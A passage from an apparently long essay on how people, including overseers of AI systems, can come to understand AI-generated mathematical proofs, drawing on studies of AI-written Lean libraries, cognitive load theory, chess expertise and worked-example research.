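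By 28 October two researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow praises both for aiming at simplicity instead of the best running time, and recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, but that the main ideas were their own. By then Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for a general audience in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

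People also did new things with the result, which is better evidence of understanding than a summary is. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the algorithm just tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number the paper does not give. The algorithm will therefore never be useful on a real computer. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) improves on Anthropic's algorithm and points out that either refutation also disproves a separate conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, which neither company had mentioned.

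Hundreds of published results had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing it with an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990. They prove that SH holds exactly when no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict SH, and the usual way of deriving hardness results still works, so specialists could begin repairing their field within weeks.

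This result was easier to absorb because the companies released papers as well as Lean code, and because the central idea is compact. In the version that *Lowered crossover points* analyses, each level of the algorithm squares the number of nodes it handles and lowers the work per unit by a constant factor. Repeated squaring gets from a small number to n in about log log n levels, which is why the reduction in work grows so slowly. Complexity theorists also already have schemas for recursion and running time, so they have little new to hold in mind. By contrast, Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the Riemann proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

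O'Donnell and Kintali could also shorten the argument by accepting a somewhat slower algorithm, because any running time that beats 2^(cn) for every c refutes ETH. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis can't be simplified this way, because a weaker estimate would leave the problem open.

These differences all point the same way, so the comparison can't show how much a written paper matters by itself. A ranking in Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) helps a little. It orders three AI-assisted results, all of which Alpöge worked on, by how "digested" they are. Two show that equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. For the Euler equations, Alpöge and two co-authors wrote a human-readable proof. For the Navier–Stokes equations, which also describe friction within the fluid, a paper gives a broadly clear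 strategy of building an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies nearby, but the result still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof ranks last and exists only as Lean code.

The subjects differ, but so does the amount of human work on the text. Alpöge and his co-author Tristan Buckmaster had long studied fluid equations. Tao (2026) noted in September that, for one of their earlier results, they had spent weeks turning arguments with a large AI contribution into an acceptable form. Buckmaster also explained some of the key ideas to Tao by phone.

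### What is inside AI-written proofs

The long Riemann proof could be an unusual case, but two studies looked at AI-written Lean code more widely. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared Mathlib with 96 projects from OpenAI's library, three smaller AI-written collections and two human research projects. One measure was how many of the steps that could be saved by avoiding repetition were actually saved. The figure was 31% for OpenAI's proofs and 73% for Mathlib. If a proof took 1,000 steps with every repeated piece written out in full and 400 with each piece written once, it would take 814 steps at OpenAI's rate and 562 at Mathlib's.

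Some of that gap comes from automation, commands that make Lean fill in routine steps. Among proofs without automation, the figures are 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib. Automation also accounts for most of the extra length of OpenAI's proofs. Intermediate claims lengthen 40% of OpenAI's proofs overall, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. A good intermediate claim saves work because the author can reuse it, but many of OpenAI's don't save any work.

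*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares three whole libraries that people review line by line, including Mathlib, with four that AI systems wrote with little or no such review. It counts inline claims, which are facts that an author states and proves inside a longer proof, where no other proof can use them, and private declarations, which code in other files cannot use. The last column covers Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which people wrote and reviewed outside the main library.

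| | Human-written libraries | AI-generated libraries | Mathlib's one-off proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 | 0.89 |
| Theorems with an inline claim | 10–21% | 25–49% | 31% |
| Private declarations | 1–4% | 14–37% | 3.3% |

The median proof was 22 to 49 tokens (words and symbols) long in the AI-generated libraries and 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. Human authors in the archive who wanted to prove a single theorem also left many facts inside their proofs, so purpose may explain this habit in the AI-generated libraries just as well as AI authorship does. But these human authors did not hide their results from other files, so purpose is a poor explanation for the private declarations.

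Asher and Pellegrino did not control for subject, and areas within Mathlib differ by a factor of 17 in inline claims. Mathlib has also had years of revision. In the closest match, between two computer science libraries on the same subject, the human-written library has 0.31 inline claims per theorem and the AI-generated one has 1.61. Neither study asked anyone to read the proofs, so the numbers measure the structure of the code, and any effect on readers is an inference.

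### Why named lemmas help

The inference is reasonable, because structure affects how much a reader must take in at once. A lemma is a smaller result that an author proves separately for use in larger ones. For example, a proof might need, in three places, the fact that a prime number dividing a product must divide one of the factors. If the author proves this afresh each time with different symbols, the reader has to follow three arguments and may not notice that they are the same. Proving it once as Euclid's lemma lets the reader follow one argument, use only the name afterwards, and with practice form a schema for the lemma.

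A lemma's statement also separates what a fact is from why it is true. Asher and Pellegrino give the example of the real numbers, which Mathlib builds from infinite sequences of fractions. Outside a few files, the library uses only general properties of the real numbers, so someone reading a theorem about them can ignore the construction. Someone who doubts the theorem can check one lemma at a time. Named lemmas are also the easiest parts of a proof to reuse in another problem, unless the author has marked them private.

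In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its size relative to a shared library. A proof that uses concepts the library already defines can be short, because the definitions don't count towards its length. Comprehensibility then depends on the reader, since a step that cites a standard theorem is short only for someone who knows the theorem. A new AI-made library of thousands of lemmas would not, at first, make proofs any shorter for human readers.

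Size is still an incomplete measure, as the longer readable edition of the Riemann proof suggests. Splitting a proof into pieces doesn't guarantee that the pieces will be reused. In two of the AI-generated libraries, Asher and Pellegrino found that half or more of the text belonged to declarations that the library used exactly once, often in chains where each lemma was used only to prove the next. Readers of such a chain have to learn many names that each help with only one later step.

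### Who should do the explaining?

The mathematician William Thurston argued in the 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. In the 1970s he had proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but his write-ups assumed a great deal of background. Within a few years people were leaving the field, partly because they expected him to solve everything in it. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others learn his way of thinking.

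In early September, before anyone had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) similarly warned that a mostly AI-generated answer could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well without a solution, so the problem's value lay mainly in the ideas that mathematicians would develop while trying to solve it. Digestion, in Tao's sense, means recovering those ideas once the problem has been solved.

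Universities have rewarded people mostly for proofs. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for understanding, and that they become a worse proxy once a machine can produce them without understanding. Sanderson proposes giving "motivated explanations" as much academic credit as new proofs have traditionally earned. That could draw people into writing explanations, but it wouldn't settle who should pay for the work.

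The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) accuses AI companies of valuing technical validity over clarity, accountability and understanding. It also says no mathematician can be fully certain that the proof is correct. The next day's checks largely resolved that objection, but not the complaint about understanding. Even the Lean and Mathlib communities left it to other mathematicians to explain the new ideas when they congratulated Alpöge.

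The companies have done some of this work. When Claude produced an earlier result related to the Riemann Hypothesis in August, Anthropic had Alpöge and another staff mathematician, Ralph Furman, study it and work out how it fitted with previous research. Anthropic staff also wrote the shortened Riemann proof. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and a third complexity theorist, Ryan Williams, to verify and study its refutation of ETH. But each company decided which results to study this way and when to release them.

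Others reply that a result can be useful long before people understand it, which fits Hales's view that mathematics matters because it gives science reliable support. Many theorems in number theory assume the generalized Riemann Hypothesis. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is guaranteed to be fast and correct if that hypothesis holds. The test now has that guarantee, even if nobody ever reads the 17 million lines. When ETH fell, researchers likewise knew at once which assumption to stop relying on.

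In both examples, people needed to know only exactly what the result stated and that it was true. A mathematician would have to understand how Claude's chain of theta lifts works to adapt it to another problem. Similarly, an overseer who must approve a training method for a new model usually has to understand how the method works.

### Can explanation keep up?

Explanations of the most prominent results have come quickly. The first simpler refutations of ETH took two days, and the shortened Riemann proof took five. But Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the Riemann proof's ideas to take years. Most results get much less attention than these two. In October alone OpenAI released 377 results, most from a single prompt each, according to the *Quanta* reporting that Torres summarises.

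If each of those results needed one month of a specialist's time to reach the clarity of Mazor and Pass's 18 pages, the work would take one specialist about 31 years. A hundred specialists could finish in under four months, if each result had a willing expert and no new results arrived in the meantime.

AI systems can speed up the writing of explanations. Sernau's team used Claude, Rubinstein's guide came largely from AI systems, and Mazor and Pass learned with ChatGPT. But a written explanation needs checking even when it accompanies a verified proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Anyone who studied the written proof would therefore have learned an argument that Lean had not checked.

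A specialist who reads one page an hour gets through about 2,000 pages a year, however quickly an AI system can produce them. A whole research community had an urgent reason to study the ETH refutation. But a small team of overseers with hundreds of results to review would have to pick a few before it understood any of them.

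## Why does unfamiliar material overload people who are already expert?

A specialist can read one page of an AI's proof ten times and still not follow it, so reading time is only part of the difficulty. One explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s. According to the theory, working memory has a small capacity, and experts can overcome this limit only with material for which they already have schemas.

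### A limit of about four

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that short-term memory holds about seven items. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) treats Miller's number as a rough estimate and puts the real limit at three to five chunks.

Researchers still disagree about how working memory is limited. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two accounts. In one, working memory has about four slots, and people lose whatever doesn't fit. In the other, people can hold any number of items, but each extra item makes the rest less precise. The measured capacity also depends on what researchers count as one unit, a problem discussed in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*. The choice between these accounts hardly matters for an overseer who meets six new terms in one sentence, because forgetting two of them and remembering all six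 vaguely can both lead to a wrong decision.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues looked for a similar limit in reasoning. They recruited 30 academics and graduate students experienced with the kind of data in the test. Each participant saw a graph of made-up results on an everyday subject and chose the description that matched it. One description might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A further variable could change that difference. Participants became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. They had the graph to work from, so forgetting the data is an unlikely explanation.

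In announcing the result, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. Participants' confidence fell along with their performance, which suggests that people can sometimes tell when they are overloaded. But someone who unknowingly drops a condition may feel fully confident about the simpler problem.

### Counting what a reader must hold together

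Sweller and colleagues distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from the material, from extraneous load, which comes from the way someone presents it. Both use the same working memory, as Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, so a reader searching for a definition has less capacity left to understand the material.

Intrinsic load depends on element interactivity, the number of items a person must hold in mind together for the material to make sense. The symbols of the chemical elements are hard to learn because there are many of them, but their interactivity is low because a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Balancing a chemical equation involves fewer items, but each one affects the others, so the student has to consider them together.

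Researchers count elements by adding one for every symbol, operation or relation that the learner has to take into account. To solve a/b = c for a, a beginner has to notice that b is a denominator, decide to remove it, multiply the left side by b, realise that the right side needs the same treatment, cancel b on the left, and see that a = cb is the answer. Sweller and colleagues count 28 elements in all. For someone who has solved hundreds of such equations, they count one, because that person retrieves the whole procedure as a single schema.

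The count therefore depends on both the material and the reader. The same AI-written report could have an interactivity of 3 for the engineer who built the system it describes and 20 for the manager who has to approve it. Length is a poor guide to interactivity. A list of 500 independent test results takes a long time to read but puts little load on working memory, while a single sentence can overload it.

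### What chess masters remember

Experts often seem to have far more working memory than other people. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that strong chess players could look at an unfamiliar position for a few seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to set it up on an empty board. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed around 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

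The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. Chase and Simon looked for these chunks in the timing of how players placed the pieces. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other usually had several chess relations, such as one defending the other, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related about as often as chance would predict. A master who can hold about five chunks of four or five pieces each can rebuild most of a board.

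Three players are very few, but a larger experiment supports the main result. Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, tested 20 players and varied the viewing time from one second to a minute. They fitted a curve to the results:

P = 100 − B · e^(−c(t − 1))

Here P is the percentage of pieces a player recalls after t seconds, 100 − B is the percentage after one second, and c is the rate at which the player picks up the rest.

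| | After one second | Rate c |
|---|---|---|
| Masters, real positions | 71% | 0.435 |
| Strong amateurs, real positions | 25% | 0.033 |
| Masters, scrambled positions | 19% | 0.018 |
| Strong amateurs, scrambled positions | 9% | 0.006 |

On these curves, a master who studies a scrambled board for a minute recalls about 72% of it, roughly what they recall of a real position after one second. The masters started lower and learned more slowly with scrambled boards than the amateurs did with real ones.

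Masters and amateurs both recalled real positions in an average of 3.4 chunks, but the masters' largest chunk averaged about 14 pieces, compared with about eight for the amateurs. Years of practice had evidently made the masters' chunks larger without increasing the number they could hold at once.

Chunks alone don't fully explain expert memory. Chess masters can remember several boards in a row, and a distracting task in between has little effect on their recall. After long training, some people can memorise up to 100 digits read out at one per second. In 1995 K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts develop a "long-term working memory", in which they store new information directly in long-term memory using cues they have already learned. In chess, the cues would be the squares of the board.

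Gobet and Simon object that a master with such a filing system would remember scrambled boards much better than masters do. They propose that masters learn templates, large familiar patterns with open slots for details that vary. A master who recognises a common opening knows where about a dozen pieces stand and only has to fill in the rest. In their computer model, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, while learning a new chunk takes eight seconds. When they switched the slots off, the model's recall after ten seconds fell from 84% to 64.5%.

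In both theories, an expert's fast memory depends on structures built through long practice. A machine-learning researcher probably has something like a template for a training method, with slots for the data, the model and the scoring rule. If an AI's new method fits this template, the researcher can take it in quickly, but otherwise has only the few units of working memory that everyone has.

### How far does an expert fall?

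An expert who meets an idea with no matching schema should have close to a beginner's capacity to handle it, but may keep some advantage. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, collected experiments that used scrambled material from chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts remembered more than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it fell to 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. Familiar fragments turn up by chance even in scrambled material, and experts recognise more of them.

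Experts lose less of their skill when the unfamiliar topic is within their own field. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), chess experts who specialised in different openings worked on positions from their own opening and from others. With their own opening, they performed like players one standard deviation stronger. They also considered fewer moves and followed each one further than they did with other openings. So an expert who moves to a neighbouring topic loses a good deal of skill but is still much better than a novice.

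AI-discovered knowledge could fall anywhere in this range. The weak-to-strong methods that Anthropic's agents found consisted mostly of standard tools, so they were closer to an unfamiliar opening than to a scrambled board. Unlike a scrambled board, a sound discovery has a hidden order to learn, and an expert who studies it long enough can build the missing schemas.

### Six definitions in one step

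Suppose an AI system invents six properties and uses them all in one step of a proof, which states that every soft, layered and balanced graph has a steady, local and smooth labelling. A graph is a network of points and lines, and a labelling assigns a number to each point. A specialist already has schemas for graphs and labellings, but all six properties are new. The reader therefore has to hold at least six new units in mind at once, when the limit is about four.

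Now suppose the proof first defines a "tame graph" as one that is soft, layered and balanced, and a "good labelling" as one that is steady, local and cheap. To learn either name, the reader has to combine three properties, which is within the limit. Once both names are familiar, the step becomes "every tame graph has a good labelling", and the load drops from six units to two.

The reader may still need the details to see why the step is true. Unpacking one name gives 3 + 1 = 4 units, which is just manageable, while unpacking both gives all six again. A good explanation would therefore use the properties of tame graphs in one stage and those of good labellings in another.

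Grouping properties under one name helps only if later steps use them together. If the next step concerns graphs that are layered but not balanced, the reader has learned the word "tame" for nothing. Written notes keep the reader from forgetting the definitions, but participants in Halford's experiment could look at their graph and still struggled to relate more than four variables. Dropping "balanced" makes the claim easier to think about, but may also make it false.

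### How long would it take to learn?

Chase and Simon estimated early on that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks, while Gobet and Simon needed 300,000 to make their model remember positions roughly as well as masters do. At eight seconds per chunk, learning that many would take roughly 111 to 667 hours.

Real players take much longer. Even the fastest seem to need about 3,000 hours of dedicated practice to become masters, or between 36 and 216 seconds for each chunk they end up with. These two rates and the laboratory figure give three estimates for a new idea:

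| New chunks to learn | At 8 seconds each | At 36 seconds | At 216 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 72 seconds | 5 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 500 | 1.1 hours | 5 hours | 30 hours |
| 10,000 | 22 hours | 100 hours | 600 hours |

Nine chunks would cover the step about tame graphs: six definitions, two groups and the step itself. Gobet and Simon's model needed 500 chunks to match strong amateurs and 10,000 to match players just below master level, so the lower rows represent a modest and a substantial body of new ideas. An overseer with 30 hours to spare might learn the modest body but is very unlikely to learn the substantial one.

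The estimate leaves out a great deal. A chess chunk is an arrangement of pieces, whereas a definition has to be understood as well as memorised. The eight-second figure comes from experiments on learning verbal material and doesn't allow for forgetting. Gobet and Simon chose the chunk counts to fit their model to players' recall and had no independent way to check them. They also think a template takes at least several minutes to build, and possibly much longer. The slower rates include some of this extra time because they come from real careers, but chess players had books and opponents who already understood the game, and people learning a new AI discovery have neither.

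### When the page adds to the load

A writer can't do much about intrinsic load without changing what the reader learns, but can reduce extraneous load. One common source of extraneous load is split attention, which occurs when readers have to combine information from different places. In the original Lean code for the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, a reader might have had to look up definitions in many files to follow one claim.

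*Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (Chandler and Sweller, 1991) reports six experiments on the effect, using lessons in electrical engineering and biology. One lesson taught trainees how to test electrical insulation. As Cooper describes it, some trainees had a diagram with separate text, while others had the same instructions written into the diagram at the points they referred to. Trainees with the integrated version did better throughout a three-month study.

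Unfamiliar material may overload experts because of the number of elements they have to process at once. When the solution to a simple geometry problem is written below the diagram, a learner has to find each angle it names, remember it and return to the text. Sweller and colleagues count about eight elements in that process, but only two when the two steps are written next to the angles.

*Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Cenkci and Schroeder, 2018) combined the results of many such experiments and also found that integrated layouts help. Paul Ginns's earlier analysis found a large benefit when the material had many interacting elements (d = 0.78), but only a small and statistically uncertain one when it had few (d = 0.28). If that pattern holds for overseers, layout matters most for the hardest parts of an AI's output.

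But distance on the page may not be the whole cause. In *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*, researchers moved text and pictures further apart in three experiments. In the one closest to a real lesson, the greater distance changed how people's eyes moved between text and picture but not how much they learned.

Putting everything in one place can also do harm. Chandler and Sweller found that when a diagram was clear by itself, people learned more without the explanatory text. This is called the redundancy effect, and it happens because readers spend effort relating two versions of the same information. Kalyuga describes Shakespeare specialists who reported a higher load when they read extracts with a modern translation after each line, because they couldn't help checking the translation against their own interpretations.

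Comparing the two versions may be worth the effort for an overseer. Only such a comparison could reveal that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof did not match its Lean proof. Redundancy research measures how well people learn from correct material, but a second version that hinders learning can still expose a mistake. It may be best to let overseers learn from one version and give them the other when they start checking.

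Teachers can also teach the parts before the whole, which researchers call pre-training. Richard Mayer and colleagues showed students a narrated animation of how a car's brakes work. Students who had first learned the name of each part and how it could move were better at solving new problems about brakes. Pollock, Chandler and Sweller taught apprentices a complicated electrical test. Some first studied the individual steps without the reasons connecting them, and then the full explanation. This helped beginners but made no clear difference to apprentices who already knew more.

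Pre-training suits the step about tame graphs, because a reader could practise recognising each property on small examples before seeing the claim. The drawback is that the parts make little sense at first. Students learning about brakes can trust their teacher that the parts will matter, but an overseer who doesn't yet know whether an AI's idea is sound may spend hours learning definitions for an idea that turns out to be wrong.

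### Can anyone measure the load?

Critics of cognitive load theory object that cognitive load is hard to measure. Many studies ask learners to rate their mental effort, but a low rating can mean that the explanation was clear, the learner gave up, or the learner never noticed the difficult part. In a review of 41 comparisons of split and integrated layouts, measures of load mostly failed to support the theory's explanation, even though the layouts often affected learning. The advice to integrate text and diagrams may therefore be right for some other reason.

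A related complaint is that the theory can explain any result afterwards. If students who have to justify each step of a proof learn more than students who don't, a researcher can say the extra effort built schemas. If they learn less, the researcher can say it overloaded them. Older versions of the theory made this especially easy because they had a third category, germane load, for effort that helps learning. Kalyuga's version drops that category but still counts helpful effort as intrinsic load and unhelpful effort as extraneous load.

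Sweller and colleagues reply that researchers can count interacting elements before an experiment and predict where an effect will appear. In four experiments published in 1994, Sweller and Chandler taught people to use computer programs. They found large split-attention and redundancy effects when the count was high and none when it was low, in a test the theory could have failed. They admit that the counts are estimates, because nobody can see exactly what a learner knows, and recommend comparing materials whose counts differ greatly.

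Researchers have a good deal of freedom in how they count elements, though. In one study, Kalyuga, Sweller and a colleague counted four elements for memorising that the area of a parallelogram is base times height. In another, they counted one for memorising sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B, on the grounds that its parts don't interact. It is hard to see why the parts of the shorter formula would interact. The count of 28 for a/b = c can't be the number of elements learners hold in mind at once either, since beginners have room for about four and still learn to solve such equations. Sweller and colleagues explain that learners take in a few elements at a time and combine them gradually, particularly when they can study a worked example. This is a sensible account, but it means the count of 28 is a poor guide to how hard the lesson will be at any one moment.

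Element counts are therefore most useful for comparison. Someone preparing an explanation can be fairly confident that a step with six new definitions is harder than the same step with two familiar names, but there's no exact number of elements at which an overseer will stop understanding.

### How much of the evidence comes from experts?

Studies of real experts support the central claim that expertise leaves the basic capacity of working memory largely unchanged. Chess masters, musicians and programmers all lose much of their advantage when the material is scrambled, and the academics in Halford's study reached their limit on a type of graph they knew how to read.

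The advice on presentation comes almost entirely from studies of students and trainees. Kalyuga notes that "expertise" in this research usually means knowing more than other learners about one narrow task, and that participants have ranged from schoolchildren to undergraduates. The Shakespeare study did test specialists, but they were reading plays they could already interpret.

The same advice may still work for overseers, because split attention and a lack of pre-training should hinder anyone who lacks the relevant schemas. But experienced researchers have coping habits that most students lack, such as writing out small cases, skipping whatever they can safely take for granted, and asking colleagues. These habits could make a poor layout matter less, but only experiments with experts could show by how much.

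## Do worked examples help experts learn a new idea?

An expert who lacks the schemas needed to understand an AI's discovery has to build them. For beginners, one of the best-tested ways to build schemas is to study worked examples, which are problems shown with their step-by-step solutions. A typical problem is to find the chance of drawing a red ball and then a white ball, without replacement, from a box of three red and two white. The solution shows that the chance of drawing red first is 3/5, and that the chance of then drawing white is 2/4 because two of the four remaining balls are white. It then multiplies the two to get 3/10.

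Worked examples should also suit experts who are new to an idea, but overseers, unlike students, may not have a teacher who knows which examples are worth studying and whether the solutions are right.

### Why study a solution instead of finding one?

In 1985 Sweller and Cooper reported five experiments on learning algebra. The first compared pupils in Years 9 and 11 with university students. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions.

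The other experiments tested whether examples could speed up this learning. One group solved ordinary problems, while the other studied solved problems and then tried similar ones. Matuschak (2024) reports in the reading notes *Sweller, J., & Cooper, G. A. (1985). The Use of Worked Examples* that when both groups had equal study time, the examples group took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors.

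The benefit disappeared when the test problems differed even modestly from the ones the students had studied. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners know a small number of schemas instead of general rules, and may learn the rules only with considerable practice on a wider range of problems. Bassok and Holyoak (1989) call weak transfer one of the most persistent findings in research on problem solving, and cite experiments in which practice on one version of a puzzle helped little with another version that had the same structure.

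Worked examples probably help because a beginner has no schema that suggests the next step, so solving a problem uses up working memory on searching for it. A beginner who reads a solution doesn't have to search, and can spend the effort on understanding why each step follows. Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, adds that beginners solving problems often copy an earlier solution and change the numbers, which can give the right answer without any understanding.

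*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies, which ranged from elementary school to university. Worked examples improved mathematics performance by an average of nearly half a standard deviation (g = 0.48). They helped both when teachers used them to introduce a skill and when students used them for practice.

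Much of this research concerns problems with a fixed procedure, which few overseers work on. But Renkl also describes lessons that use examples to teach finding proofs, analysing legal cases and diagnosing patients, where people have only rules of thumb. These examples are harder to learn from because learners must follow both the subject of the example and the skill it teaches. In one lesson on how to argue, two people discuss whether to bring the lynx back to a German forest, and the learner has to follow the discussion while also noticing how a counterargument works. Learners who know little about an example's subject tend to learn less of the skill, so Renkl recommends an easy subject. An overseer's first example of a new method should therefore come from a problem the overseer already knows well, even if the method's most impressive success was on a different problem.

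### Pairs, gaps and contrasts

Examples work better when learners also have problems to solve. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000) point out in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* that Sweller's classic studies mostly compared problems alone with a mixture of examples and problems. The order matters too. In *Learning from Examples*, Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000) describe an experiment by Trafton and Reiser with lessons in the programming language LISP. Students who solved a matching problem right after each of six examples were later faster and more accurate than students who studied all six examples before solving all six problems.

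Going from a complete solution to an unsolved problem is still a big jump. Renkl and colleagues tried to make it smaller by removing the solution one step at a time, a technique called fading. Two ninth-grade classes in Germany learned to calculate the cost of running electrical devices, which takes three steps. One class got a complete example, then one without its last step, then one without its last two steps, and finally a problem with no solution. The other class got a complete example followed by an unsolved problem, twice. Both classes had to work out the same number of steps.

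Both classes scored 24% on a test before the lesson. Two days after it, the fading class scored 79% on problems with the same structure and the other class scored 62%, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations. On problems with a different structure, the scores were 36% and 21%, but that gap could be due to chance. The study had only 35 pupils, and one of the researchers taught both classes. A second experiment randomly assigned 54 psychology students to the two kinds of lesson and also found that fading helped on similar problems. Students made fewer errors while learning with fading, which seemed to explain why they did better.

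Learners need to see more than one example to apply an idea more widely. Atkinson and colleagues describe a study by Reed and Bolstad on word problems about people working at different speeds. Students who saw one simple and one complex example did better than those who saw a single example, even when the single example came with written instructions. But two examples can mislead if they share an irrelevant feature. Quilici and Mayer taught students to recognise which of three statistical methods a problem needed. One group saw each method with a different set of stories, so students could identify the method from the story alone. The other group saw the same few stories with all three methods. Only the second group learned to sort new problems by method, while the first did no better than students who had seen no examples.

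With contrasting cases, the learner compares cases that look alike but need different treatment, or cases that look different but work the same way. Ryan and Snoddy (2014), in *Feature Matching Facilitates Analogy Based Transfer*, note that people who compare unfamiliar problems often work out the structure they share, although this is harder with algebra word problems. An overseer who has seen an AI's method succeed three times on mathematics and fail three times on code may well learn to use it for mathematics, when the real reason for the results is some other difference between the two sets of problems.

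### Examples with mistakes in them

In some lessons, learners get a wrong solution and have to find and explain the mistake. This is closer to an overseer's job than studying correct solutions, because an overseer often receives finished work that may contain mistakes.

Trials have produced different findings about who benefits. *Evoking Learning by Examples through Reducing Misconceptions and Highlighting Procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023) compared ordinary problem solving with three kinds of lessons that used algebra examples. All three reduced misconceptions, which explained why students did better on a test of algebra concepts. Students who saw incorrect examples also gave more principled explanations of the procedures, which helped them solve problems later. An earlier trial by Barbieri and Booth, discussed in the same paper, found that incorrect examples helped students with little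 prior knowledge most, but it had only 81 eighth-grade students. A US government review, What Works Clearinghouse's *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2026), accepted the earlier trial with reservations because many participants had dropped out.

Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl found in 2007 that studying a mix of correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems helped students with good prior knowledge on unfamiliar problems, while weaker students did better with correct solutions only.

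One likely reason for the disagreement is that some mistakes are much easier to find than others. *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples* describes an experiment in which beginners looked for syntax errors, which break the language's rules (a missing bracket, for example), and semantic errors, which leave a program that runs but does the wrong thing. The beginners found and corrected many of the syntax errors and learned from doing so. They rarely found the semantic errors, and those errors made no difference to their learning.

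The most dangerous mistakes in an AI's work resemble semantic errors, since every line may look fine. An overseer who is new to a method will probably miss them and learn nothing from the search. So it makes sense to start with correct examples, add faulty ones once the overseer has a chance of finding the fault, and always reveal the answer afterwards. The meta-analysis also supports starting with correct examples, because they had larger effects than incorrect ones or a mixture. But its studies measured how well people do mathematics, not how well they spot faults in someone else's work. For an overseer, practice at finding faults may be worth learning the method somewhat more slowly.

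### Explaining each step to oneself

People can read a solution without learning much from it. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues asked undergraduates to think aloud while they studied a physics textbook and then gave them 19 problems. The better students solved 82% of them and the weaker ones 46%. The better students had also given more self-explanations, meaning reasons for a step that go beyond the text.

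This doesn't show that the explanations caused the difference, since better students may explain more. But in a later study by Chi and colleagues, eighth-grade pupils who had learned to self-explain learned more from a text on blood circulation than pupils who read it twice. Renkl found two successful styles among college students, though most students used neither. Some tried to predict the next step before looking at it, and others connected each step to a general principle.

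Renkl recommends printing questions next to worked examples, such as "Which principle does this step use?" But Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples had a smaller effect in studies with such prompts than in studies without them. The two kinds of studies may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that prompts do harm. Prompts can also draw attention to the wrong thing. In research on argument, questions about the topic being discussed made people learn less about how to argue.

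Prompts to self-explain may also be useless when the lesson has already given the reasons. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson found that the prompts added no benefit when a teacher also taught children the underlying concepts. If this is because the lesson had already given the reasons, self-explanation should be most useful for texts that leave out many of their reasons, such as mathematical proofs.

### Two experiments with proofs

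In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), Hodds, Alcock and Inglis tested self-explanation training with mathematics students at Loughborough University in England. The training took about 20 minutes and taught students to identify the main idea in each line of a proof and connect it to earlier lines or to what they already knew.

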